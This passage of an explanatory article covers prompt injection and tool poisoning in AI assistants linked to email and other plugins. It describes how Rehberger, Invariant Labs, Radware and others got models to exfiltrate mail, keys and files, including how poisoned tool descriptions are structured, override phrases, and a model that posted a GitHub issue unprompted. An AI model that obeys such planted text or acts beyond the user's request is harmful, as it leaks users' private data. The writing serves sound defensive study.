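# Deceptive plugins and prompt injection in AI assistants connected to email and other tools

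## How an assistant with several plugins works, and where trust enters

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a language model, a program that reads and writes text. On its own, the model cannot open a mailbox or look up today's exchange rate. It does such things by calling tools, each of which is a single function, such as "search email". A plugin is any third-party add-on that supplies tools to the assistant. A connector is a plugin that links the assistant to the user's account on another service, such as email.

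Users often run several plugins in one session, some from large companies and some from authors they know nothing about. The model can carry data from any plugin to any other. This lets an assistant find a hotel bill in the user's email, convert the total into another currency and record the result in a spreadsheet, but it also means that a plugin with no access to the mailbox can receive the contents of emails.

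### The tool call

Most assistants now reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on its author's. The client is the application that runs the model, holds the connections to the plugins and asks the user for approvals. (MCP's own documents divide this role between a "host" and its "clients"; the difference does not matter here.)

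Suppose the user asks what 200 euros comes to in yen, and has a currency converter installed.

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs tool calls, each tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a list of the arguments the tool takes. The converter's arguments would be an amount and two currency codes.
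2. The client puts these definitions into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything. The user's question goes into the same context.
3. The model writes a call: the name of the tool, with 200, EUR and JPY as its arguments.
4. The client passes the call to the server, which runs its code and returns a result.
5. The client adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The model now answers the user or writes another call, in which case the loop goes round once more.

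Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model doesn't receive the tool's code either, so until the first result comes back, the definition is its only information about the tool. Anthropic's *Define tools* therefore tells developers that detailed descriptions are "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences on what a tool does and when to use it. This is good advice for an honest developer, but it also means that a useful assistant has to act on text that plugin authors write.

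The arguments the model passes to a tool deserve as much attention as the tool's description. In the hotel example, the model reads the amount in an email and copies it into a call to the converter, so the converter's author legitimately receives a piece of the mailbox. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* describes the same movement of data in ChatGPT's research mode, where data from Outlook can end up in a query to an unrelated tool. These runs often last more than ten minutes with nobody watching.

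One principle in the Model Context Protocol architecture document is that a server should not have access to the whole conversation or to other servers. The connections follow this principle, so the converter has no direct connection to the mailbox. But the model reads what every plugin returns and writes the arguments for every plugin, so one plugin's output can affect what the model sends to another.

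### Instructions and data in one stream

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, tool definitions go into the system message, the opening block of context where a developer normally sets the rules for the model. Anthropic's interface similarly builds one system prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's instructions. Some applications load rarely used definitions only when the model searches for them, but these still end up in the context.

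Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe what the model receives as one continuous stream, in which tags mark each passage as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The model is supposed to use these tags to give system text priority over the user's and to treat a tool's output as information rather than instructions. To test this, the researchers trained classifiers on models' internal activity to estimate which role a model assigns to a passage. Style affected the assigned role more than the tag did, and text that sounded like a user registered largely as user text even inside a tool's tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least role confusion and 70% where they measured the most.

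Models are meant to give a web page fetched by a tool the least authority of anything in the context, and to give a tool description nearly the most because it is in the system message. Whether a given model follows this ranking has to be tested, but a plugin's author starts in a better position to influence the model than a web page's author does.

Prompt injection is text from someone other than the user or developer that a model follows as if it were an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says it happens because everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens" before the model reads it. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user persuades the model to break its own rules. In indirect prompt injection,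 the text arrives through content or tools, and the user is the victim and may never see it.

### What account permissions check

Connecting a mailbox usually involves OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on someone's account without learning the password. The user signs in at the mail service and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The service then issues a token that the application sends with each request. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* notes that even after a company's administrator has added a custom app, each employee must link an account before using it.

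Permissions, called scopes, limit what the tools can do, though not always tightly. In the OpenAI guide to connectors, the tools that read Outlook mail need a scope named Mail.Read. The Gmail tools only search and read mail, but they need a scope named gmail.modify.

Tokens are also specific to a service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids a server from accepting a token that was not issued for it, and the converter never holds the mailbox token. But OAuth cannot establish whether a request originated with the user. When the assistant requests last week's mail, the request carries a valid token whether the user asked for the mail or the assistant was following a sentence in a web page.

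Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* uses the term in its usual sense, for a privileged service that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. (MCP's security guidance uses it for a narrower flaw, in which an attacker exploits a server's sign-in procedure to obtain a token without the user's consent.) The converter's author isn't allowed to read the user's mail, so the author's best course is to get the assistant, which is allowed, to read it.

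### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP servers and skills

This arrangement is older than MCP. When OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, each came with a manifest file containing two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. The plugin's author wrote both, and the format didn't require them to match. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, reported that testers had found ways for plugins to perform prompt injection and send fraudulent email if released without safeguards. Two months later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger stole email through two ordinary plugins, as Willison (2023) recorded in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*.

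OpenAI later retired those plugins, and MCP spread across the industry. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and Claude's directory listed over 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). OpenAI is also replacing its built-in connectors with MCP servers, and models released after September 1, 2026 do not support the connectors. The word "plugin" has meanwhile come back into use. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* uses it for add-ons built on MCP servers and advises developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their add-ons. Another kind of plugin is the skill, a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a model loads when a task calls for it.

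Through all these changes, each add-on's developer has written the text that tells the model how to use it. The main check on how the model then uses the add-on is the user's approval of individual calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends this approval but doesn't require it, so a client that runs every call without asking still conforms to the standard. In a post on tool annotations, the MCP maintainers observe that most clients treat the installation of a server as the sign that the user trusts it and draw no further distinctions.

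### The lethal trifecta

Exfiltration means sending data to a party that should not have it. Willison argues that an assistant is vulnerable to exfiltration whenever it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that tell the assistant to send the private data through the external channel.

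A user might connect four plugins to one assistant. The first is an email connector that can search and read the mailbox but cannot send mail. The second is a workflow automation service, such as Zapier, that moves records between the user's other applications. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare* reported in 2023 that Zapier's plugin connected ChatGPT to Gmail, Google Sheets and Trello. The third is web search, and the fourth is a currency converter by an unknown author that the user found in a public directory.

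| Plugin | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email connector, read-only | Yes, the mailbox | Yes, anyone can write to the address | No |
| Workflow automation | Yes, records in the linked applications | Sometimes, such as replies to a public form | Yes, messages and new records |
| Web search | No | Yes, any page | Yes, search terms and page addresses |
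| Currency converter, as advertised | No | No | Barely, an amount and two currency codes |

Only the workflow service could complete a theft by itself, and only if one of its linked applications takes in text from outside. The read-only email connector could be used for theft if the assistant also had web search. A stranger's email could instruct the assistant to copy data from the rest of the mailbox into the address of a web page and then fetch that page. PromptArmor's *The risks of connectors in your AI applications* points out that the server receiving these requests can log every one. This attack requires no bug in either plugin and no wrongdoing by their developers.

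PromptArmor's other example involves two connectors and no web search. One connector reads a company's internal articles, and the other reads and answers customers' support tickets. A customer files a ticket containing an injection, and the assistant posts an internal article as its reply. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists more pairs of tools that each comply with policy but violate it when chained, such as a database query followed by an email. The MCP maintainers therefore describe the risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server". Whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the assistant can call.

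In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how rarely a single tool has all three capabilities. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers, sorted them into essentially the same three categories, and ran the suspicious ones to confirm their labels.

- 1,062 tools had at least one of the capabilities.
- 19 had two or more.
- 2 had all three.

The collection includes 487 tools that take in outside text, 406 that read private data and 190 that can send data out. Choosing one tool for each role gives more than 37 million combinations in theory, but a reviewer who checked each tool separately for all three abilities would pass nearly every one. The counts are probably low, since about 30% of the servers needed credentials that were hard to obtain.

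Most of those combinations would serve no sensible task, which seems to make an attack less likely to succeed. Zhao and colleagues assembled ten chains from popular servers and ran each ten times with automatic approval. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 runs. The one chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for creating folders in a record collection, which the model had little reason to use together. The three capabilities make theft possible, but whether it happens also depends on the model. On a more natural chain, every attempt failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, while most succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

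### What a hostile plugin brings with it

The converter's row in the table takes the converter at its word. If its author is hostile, two of the entries change.

The converter's description and every result it returns are untrusted content. The client places the description in the context automatically, so the attacker doesn't need the assistant to open a particular email. The converter's arguments can also send data out, because whatever the model writes into them goes to code that the converter's author controls. The author also writes the schema and can add an argument that takes free text. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, illustrates this with a tool for adding two numbers that also takes a "sidenote". The converter has no private data of its own, but the email connector gives the assistant access to plenty.

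In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) added fewer than 25 lines of code to the sample weather server from the official MCP documentation. The additions were a tool that sends data to an outside address and a ready-made prompt that presented the user's bank balance as necessary for "budget-conscious weather recommendations". They installed this server in Claude Desktop next to a separate server linked to one author's real Monzo bank account. The weather server had no connection to the bank server. When the author asked for a forecast, the assistant found and called the balance tool, then passed the balance of £1,469.36 to the weather server's sending tool, along with the user's location and the time.

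Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each call, including the last. The researcher was the one clicking "allow", so the experiment shows that the attack is possible but not how many users would approve the calls. It also supports the warning in OpenAI's guide that a malicious server can steal data from anything that enters the model's context, whichever plugin put it there.

### Four cases

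An assistant with these four plugins can lose the user's mail in several ways, and each needs a different defence because the fault lies in a different place.

A plugin that works as described can still pass an attacker's text to the assistant. The web search tool, for example, can return a page that an attacker wrote. Even a careful inspection of the plugin would not reveal the attack, because the malicious text is in the page. Rehberger demonstrated this kind of attack in 2023.

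With a deceptive description, the attacker is the plugin's author. The currency converter may work correctly, but its description also contains instructions about the mailbox. This attack, called tool poisoning, can take effect even in a session where nobody converts currency, because the model reads the description whether or not it calls the tool. The instructions are in plain text, but the client may show the user only a summary of the description.

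A plugin can collect more data than it needs without using hidden commands. Its schema includes an argument the job does not require, such as recent correspondence about a payment "for context", and the model supplies it. This is harder to classify because many honest developers also collect more than they need, and the definition alone may not show whether the developer is honest.

A plugin with a truthful description and a short list of arguments can still contain malicious code. For example, a currency converter can return the right number of yen while also doing something else. If the plugin runs on its author's machine, it can misuse only what the model sends it. If it runs on the user's machine and the client doesn't confine it, it has the same privileges as the client and can read the user's files directly. The model plays no part in that theft, so training it to resist injection would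 not help.

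## An honest plugin that passes on a stranger's instructions

Johann Rehberger's theft of email through ChatGPT in May 2023 used two plugins that both worked as advertised. WebPilot fetched web pages for ChatGPT to summarize. Zapier let ChatGPT read the user's email, Google Drive and Slack once the user had granted it access through OAuth. Rehberger wrote neither plugin and needed only some text on a web page.

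### The WebPilot and Zapier demonstration

Rehberger first noticed the problem in a harmless form, when text on a web page made ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin. A Tom's Hardware reporter repeated the test for *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* by adding a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii to the end of a copied article. ChatGPT summarized the article correctly, said it was time to plan the trip, and launched Expedia without asking. The reporter lost nothing because Expedia's plugin only offered links to three flights.

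For a more serious test, Rehberger looked for a plugin that acts with the user's authority and chose Zapier. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, describes the attack as follows.

1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to read the page, and WebPilot fetches it.
3. The instructions enter the model's context along with the rest of the page, and ChatGPT starts to follow them.
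4. ChatGPT calls Zapier to get the user's latest email, summarizes it, and encodes the summary so that it can form part of a web address.
5. ChatGPT adds the encoded summary to the end of an address on the attacker's server.
6. ChatGPT calls WebPilot again to open that address. The request reaches the attacker's server with the summary in it.

WebPilot both brought in the stranger's instructions and sent out the user's data. The two tasks looked the same because each time ChatGPT gave WebPilot an address and it fetched the page.

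Rehberger's injected text was a few lines of plain English. He opened with a heading in capitals that presented the rest as new and important instructions, his usual way of getting a model's attention. He then told ChatGPT three times to print nothing, to keep the page's own content out of its reply. The one exception was a short notice that the injection had worked, which he included for the demonstration and a real attacker would leave out. Next, he told ChatGPT to find the latest email, reduce it to 20 words, encode the result, attach it to the address and open the address. Because ChatGPT sometimes stopped to ask for confirmation, he added that no permission was necessary and gave a smooth user experience as the reason.

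Most of this text served to keep the task running and hidden. Rehberger also made sure the injection worked inside the code of an ordinary web page. The attacker therefore doesn't have to own the page and could, for example, post the text as a comment or product review.

Rehberger showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it did. Tom's Hardware observed that a chatbot might follow injected instructions half the time or less, but that even a 10% success rate would be good for an attacker working at scale.

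### Cross-plugin request forgery

Rehberger called the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a much older attack on web browsers. In CSRF, someone visits a hostile page while signed in to another site. The page makes the browser send a request to that site, and the browser automatically attaches the cookie that proves the user has signed in. The site accepts the cookie and carries out the request. Rehberger's example is a web page that changes the firewall settings on the visitor's home router. With ChatGPT, the assistant takes the place of the browser as the confused deputy, and the OAuth token takes the place of the cookie.

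The plugin version is easier for the attacker in one respect. A CSRF attacker has to know the exact form of the request the other site expects, whereas Rehberger could ask for "the latest email" in ordinary words and leave ChatGPT to choose the tool and fill in its arguments.

The more important difference is that attackers can also exploit read requests in ChatGPT. On the web, a forged request can change a password or make a payment, but a forged request to display the inbox gains the attacker nothing, because browsers normally prevent one site's page from seeing another site's response. Web developers have therefore concentrated their CSRF defences on requests that change something. In ChatGPT, the result of a read goes into the same context as the attacker's instructions, and the model can copy it into its next call. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*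 warns that read operations are vulnerable too.

A plugin call that only reads data can still be unsafe. In Rehberger's demonstration, Zapier read an email and WebPilot opened a page, and neither call changed anything. A client that asked for approval only before making changes would have allowed the whole attack.

### Zapier's fix and the Chat with Code plugin

Zapier responded promptly by requiring authenticated confirmation from the user. Rehberger explained that without authentication, an attacker could also instruct ChatGPT to click the confirmation link. ChatGPT could have done this through WebPilot, which opens links. Authenticated confirmation requires the user's own login, which the model does not have. The standard defence against CSRF is similar. A site puts a secret value into its own forms and rejects any request without it.

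The fix protected only Zapier's users, and each of the other developers had to build something like it. According to Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger downloaded the details of every plugin in ChatGPT's store to see how many might need one. OpenAI had approved 445, of which 51 used OAuth, a rough sign that a plugin acts on the user's behalf or can reach personal data. Rehberger tried a few of the 51 and found more that were open to the attack, with consequences including stolen secrets and code running on remote machines. The post does not give the number tried, so the 51 are only candidates for the attack.

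By then OpenAI had published criteria under which it would reject any plugin that acted without the user's confirmation. Rehberger concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing this, and offered as evidence Chat with Code, a plugin that connected ChatGPT to the user's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code in repositories. In the demonstration, a hostile page read through WebPilot made ChatGPT switch all of the user's private repositories to public. ChatGPT doesn't have to send the attacker anything, because anyone can download a public repository.

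Rehberger had contacted OpenAI at least four times over several months with little result, and some plugin developers never replied. Then a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue (a public note about a problem) on GitHub without being asked, in a conversation where the plugins Chat with Code and Link Reader were enabled. The story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News and led OpenAI to withdraw Chat with Code a few hours later for failing to ask for confirmation. There was apparently no attacker, but the incident shows that the missing confirmation affected a real user and that a model can misuse a plugin without anyone trying to make it do so. Other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store.

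### How common the parts of the chain are

MCP servers offer the same kinds of function as the plugins of 2023. Zhao and colleagues found at least one of the three capabilities needed for a theft in 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of those they collected. This percentage is not the share of tools with a security flaw.

The researchers collected servers from two public directories and a GitHub list, keeping only those packaged to run with a standard command. A language model read each tool's description and schema and marked which of the three capabilities the tool might have. Three reviewers checked these labels and settled disagreements by majority vote, which left 5,666 tools that looked risky. The researchers then had an assistant in Cursor, a code editor, call the tools one by one. Where they could, they planted fake secrets and marked text to see what each tool actually read or sent. After another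 round of review, fewer than one in five of the 5,666 remained. The rest were not all shown to be harmless, since some servers would not run properly or needed a complicated setup, such as a database.

A tool that sends email is on the final list simply because it does what its users want, so the survey measures how easily an attacker can find the parts. They are very easy to find. Of the 1,360 servers, 370 had at least one such tool, and 82 of these had 100 or more stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. The parts also turn up where one would expect, in kinds of server that a programmer might well use together. About 37% of communication and email servers could send data out, 29% of servers for software development and testing could read private data, and 28% of social media servers could bring in outside text.

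The most reliable of the researchers' ten chains succeeded in 8 of 10 runs. It combined a tool that fetches web pages, a tool that reads local files and a tool that sends mail through Gmail. Another chain, which succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. An email carrying instructions made the assistant list the user's older emails and send them on. The attack therefore doesn't require a second plugin if the mail connector can both read and send.

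Zhao and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the model, and most of their results support this. GPT-4.1 is an exception. The chain that ends in Gmail succeeded against it in 9 of 15 attempts in the client Codex, 1 of 15 in Cursor, and none in two others. The client's instructions and settings may make a large difference when a model is neither very resistant nor very easy to fool.

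Forceful and polite versions of the instructions worked equally well against the two weakest models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each succeeding in 84% of attempts. A third version was in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits that people can't read at a glance. It still succeeded in 49% of attempts, and a filter looking for suspicious phrases would have found none.

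The test conditions favoured the attacker because approval was automatic and the simulated user asked for the hostile page directly. The researchers did not test instructions that form a small part of a long, otherwise normal page, though they cite other work suggesting that this can be enough. They also cite usage figures from Anthropic in which about 20% of new users, and over 40% of experienced ones, let the assistant run everything without asking. The success rates are a fair guide to what would happen to those users with the same models, but are closer to an upper limit for everyone else.

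### Connected mail and calendars in 2025 and 2026

An attacker who uses a web page can reach only users who happen to visit it. If the assistant is connected to a mailbox or calendar, the attacker can choose the victim, because anyone who knows an email address can send it a message or an invitation.

Eito Miyamura, the founder of the security company EdisonWatch, demonstrated this in 2025 against ChatGPT's newly added MCP connectors, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails*. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation containing instructions. The victim doesn't need to accept it. When the victim later asks ChatGPT to check the calendar and help prepare for the day, ChatGPT reads the instructions, searches the inbox for sensitive information and emails it to the attacker.

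ChatGPT offered these connectors only in developer mode at the time, and the user had to approve each action by hand. Miyamura expected people to click "approve" without looking, but the demonstration did not test that. EdisonWatch did not report the finding to OpenAI because it considered the weakness already well known and not specific to ChatGPT, so no particular fix followed. SecurityWeek named no victims.

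Two demonstrations by researchers at the security company Radware show that blocking one way of sending data out can leave others open. In the first, called ShadowLeak, an email with almost invisible text made ChatGPT's research mode take data from a connected Gmail account and send it to an outside server. Radware reported this in June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). By the time of the second, ZombieAgent, ChatGPT refused to add data to the end of a web address, the step Rehberger's demonstration had relied on. Radware got round this by preparing a separate address for each letter and digit, as eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* describes. ChatGPT could then spell out the stolen data by opening the addresses in order, without altering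 any of them. OpenAI patched this in mid-December.

In September 2026 the security company Check Point reported a way to get data out of ChatGPT that would not have appeared in any list of a user's plugins. ChatGPT runs code in containers that are supposed to isolate each customer's session, but containers belonging to different accounts could read and write data on the same internal service for software packages. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) explains how the researchers used this service to pass messages secretly between accounts. The attacker left a command there. The victim's ChatGPT answered an ordinary question and, in the same turn, collected the command, read email from the connected Gmail account and left the results for the attacker's own ChatGPT account to pick up, so the attacker needed no server.

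In Check Point's attack, the victim had to paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured) with one hidden in its settings. The instructions therefore did not come from a connector, and the attack required more action from the victim than one sent by email. The hidden channel had closed by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that the service was no longer running. eSecurity Planet mentioned no victims.

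The most recent case involves no third-party plugin. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft applications, and it can read a user's work email, chats and files. In June 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that stole data from Copilot with a single email. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

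On December 3, 2026, the same team, now at Cato Networks, published three more attacks of this kind. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) calls them "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click on anything. All three begin with an email that contains hidden instructions and can sit unread in the inbox. When the user asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material and follows the instructions. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three ways the data then left.

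- **Images.** Copilot put the data into the address of an image in its answer. When the user's browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing service fetched it from the attacker's server and passed the data along.
- **Files.** Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's background processing of the file later sent the data out.
- **Code.** Copilot can run Python programs in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network access. The researchers got round the restriction and sent the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical.

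Each of these is a useful feature that nobody would describe as a tool for sending messages. Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the code route on September 17, the file route on November 11 and the image route on November 15, about three months after learning of it. Microsoft made all the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Miyamura's victim could at least have refused, but the Copilot attack gave the user no chance to do so because it did not require them to approve any permissions, as Nexo Causal points out in *ReLeak* (2026). Cato knows of no real attacks that used these flaws. That is somewhat reassuring, but a victim would have had little to notice, since the email could stay unread and the request to Copilot was genuine. Nexo Causal suggests that an investigator would have to match records of the incoming email, the user's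 question to Copilot, and the outgoing request.

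## Instructions hidden in a tool's description

A plugin's author can give the model instructions through the plugin's own description, without using a web page or an email. Within months of ChatGPT's first plugins, descriptions were already affecting it in unexpected ways, though the developers in those cases probably meant no harm.

### Early signs in ChatGPT's plugin store

In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) studied the 268 plugins in ChatGPT's store on June 6, 2023, and a few later ones. They built a taxonomy of attacks, sorted first by the parties involved (plugin and user, plugin and ChatGPT, or two plugins) and then by the attacker's goal. They read each plugin's manifest and technical specification for signs that it could carry out one of the attacks, tried the suspicious plugins in ChatGPT, and revised the taxonomy when they found something new.

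The researchers counted 35 plugins that could harvest users' data, 14 that could capture requests on a whole topic, 12 that could capture requests meant for another plugin, and 6 that could take over the ChatGPT session. They point out that bugs or poor security practices could explain these capabilities as easily as malice.

AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write product listings for Amazon, could take over a session. Its description included an instruction to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but with AMZPRO switched on, it answered an Urdu request in English without calling the plugin. The rule applied for the rest of the session. AMZPRO's developer presumably wanted English listings and wrote the rule too broadly. A hostile developer could have put a rule about the user's data in the description.

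Other descriptions steered users away from competitors. Expedia's description told ChatGPT to use its plugin "ALWAYS" and for "ANY" travel question. When the researchers also installed two rival travel plugins, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which the user preferred, though the test doesn't show that the emphatic wording was the reason. Lexi Shopper, which recommended products from Amazon, had the word "Amazon" in its description. ChatGPT sent it requests even from a user who had asked for no third-party service.

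Iqbal and colleagues reported all these issues to OpenAI, which concluded that they posed no security risk to the platform. At least one plugin's developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, but OpenAI did not fix it.

### Private files in a spare argument

On April 1, 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs showed how a hostile developer could exploit a tool's description in MCP, and named the attack "tool poisoning." Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports two experiments in the code editor Cursor, both with a tool that adds two numbers.

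The first tool took the two numbers and a piece of text named "sidenote", which addition doesn't need. Willison's example of an adding tool is a simplified version. The description the model saw gave the tool's purpose, followed by a block labelled as important. The block told the model to read two files before using the tool and put their contents in the sidenote, and warned that the tool would not work otherwise. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include the credentials for the user's other servers, including Zapier's. The other held the user's private SSH key, which can give access to remote machines. The block also told the model to talk about the mathematics of addition and not mention the files, on the grounds that this might upset the user.

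The user had only asked for a sum. Cursor asked for confirmation before running the tool, but the confirmation window showed a simplified tool name and little of what the model was about to send. The expanded view didn't show the SSH key either.

Both files went to the malicious server inside an ordinary-looking call. If the server runs on its author's machine, the data has already left the user's computer. A server on the user's machine would still have to send the data out, and could often have read the files without the model's help. Tool poisoning therefore helps an attacker most when the plugin runs on another machine, or when the data is in an account, such as a mailbox, that the assistant can open but the plugin can't.

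### Mail redirected by a tool that never runs

In the second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious one again offered an adding tool. This time, the adding tool's description included instructions for using the email tool. It said that, as long as the adding tool was available, every email had to go to one particular address, with the real recipient's address in the body. The stated reason was a technical problem with mail routing, and the description said that doing anything else would cause a crash and data loss.

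The user asked Cursor to email a named recipient, but Cursor sent the email to the attacker. Cursor's messages to the user did not mention the change, which appeared only in the arguments of the call that sent the email. The email went through the trusted server with the user's own authority. The malicious server's adding tool never ran, so anyone searching the log for calls to that server would have found none.

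Invariant Labs calls it shadowing when one plugin's description changes how the model uses another plugin's tool. (In *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks on MCP, "tool shadowing" instead means imitating the name and description of a trusted tool.) Iqbal and colleagues' earlier taxonomy includes something close to what Invariant Labs describes, a plugin that alters data on its way to another plugin. They found two plugins capable of this, but they expected the alteration to come from a plugin's response rather than its description.

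A second security company soon confirmed that a description can take effect as soon as the client connects to the server. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) presents a tool whose description told the model to put an extra command before every command it ran on the user's computer. The extra command let every account on the machine read and change the user's home folder. The description also listed everyday questions, such as how much disk space the user had, and told the model to apply the rule to them without calling the tool. The clients and models the company tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction.

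### The parts of a poisoned description

These descriptions share much the same structure. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoned tools based on 45 real MCP servers, identifies three parts that make them effective.

- **Trigger.** This tells the model when to act, for example before any operation on a file.
- **Action.** This is the harmful step, such as reading a private key or changing a recipient.
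- **Justification.** This gives an innocent reason for the action, such as a security check.

In Invariant's email experiment, the trigger was any use of the email tool, the action was changing the recipient, and the justification was a supposed routing problem.

An honest description often has the same parts. A developer might write that the model must look up a customer's number before it opens an order, because the order tool accepts only numbers. A model that ignored every such rule would be useless with many tools, so it has to judge whether the required action makes sense for the tool being described. A rule about another plugin's tool should raise suspicion, but AMZPRO shows that an apparently honest developer can also write an overly broad rule.

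Wang and colleagues tested three designs. In the simplest, the poisoned tool is described as doing something ordinary, such as telling the time. When the user asks for the time, the description gets the model to read a private file first. The second presents the tool as a background security check that takes effect when the user asks for any file operation. The third changes an argument in a call the user wanted, as in Invariant's email experiment. The third design worked most often, probably because the call otherwise matches the user's request.

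In every design, a legitimate tool does the harm and the poisoned tool never runs. Wang and colleagues chose this approach partly because a call to a familiar tool looks less suspicious. A familiar tool may also have permissions that a client would not grant to a new one.

Emphatic wording matters much less than Invariant's examples suggest. When Wang and colleagues added an "important" label to their descriptions, the average success rate rose by only 2.0%, and an order to ignore all previous instructions raised it by 2.6%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the label reduced the success rate for changing an argument from 47.7% to 6.4%. A scanner that looked only for capital letters and urgent phrases would therefore miss descriptions that work about as well without them.

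Text that works in a web page can fail in a tool description, partly because instructions in a description need a trigger. When Rehberger's page told ChatGPT to fetch the latest email, ChatGPT had just read the page and was about to decide what to do next, so a direct command was enough. A tool description enters the context before the user's request, among the descriptions of many other tools. It is unclear when a direct command there should apply, whereas a rule about file operations applies as soon as the user asks for a file operation.

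Wang and colleagues tested this by taking injections from InjecAgent, a benchmark that places them in tools' results, and moving them into tools' descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B, a small model, the moved injections succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning mode on and never with it off. Descriptions written for the purpose succeeded 41.8% of the time with reasoning on and 14% with it off. The researchers suggest that the moved injections did worse because they had no trigger and because they had lost the prominence of being the newest text in the context. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations, and it covers only one model. Still, a client's good results against hostile web pages are weak evidence that it will resist a hostile tool description.

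### The currency converter and the user's mail

The currency converter from the public directory could use shadowing against the user who has four plugins. That user's email connector can only read mail, so the attack would have to send the mail out through the workflow automation service.

The converter's author starts the description with an accurate sentence about converting currencies, then adds a rule. If an outgoing message mentions a sum of money, the assistant must address it to the author and put the intended recipient's address in the text. The stated reason is that sums of money must first go through a service that checks the exchange rate.

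1. The user starts a session, and the client puts the definitions of all the tools into the context, along with the converter's rule.
2. The user asks the assistant to find a hotel bill in the mailbox and send the total to a colleague. The bill is already in the right currency, so the task doesn't involve the converter.
3. The model finds the bill through the email connector.
4. The model writes a call to the workflow service's email tool. The message contains the total, as the user wanted, but the recipient is the converter's author.
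5. The client asks the user to approve a call to the workflow service, which is what the user expects to see.
6. The workflow service receives a valid token with the request and sends the email.

The author could then forward the email to the colleague so nobody would notice it was missing. Blocking the converter's network connection would not have prevented the theft, because the converter didn't send or receive anything.

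The converter's author could also get the model to include material that the user never meant to send. Invariant Labs demonstrated this with WhatsApp in a follow-up that Willison describes. A malicious server offered a "fact of the day" tool with a harmless description, then replaced the description with one that shadowed the tool for sending WhatsApp messages. When the user sent a short greeting, the model changed the recipient to the attacker's number and attached recent messages it had retrieved earlier in the session. The converter's author could similarly tell the model to add other emails from the mailbox to the end of the message about the hotel bill.

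If the user disconnected the workflow service, the assistant would have no tool for sending email, so this redirection would fail. The author could still try to collect the data through one of the converter's own arguments, as Invariant did with the sidenote argument.

### What the attack needs

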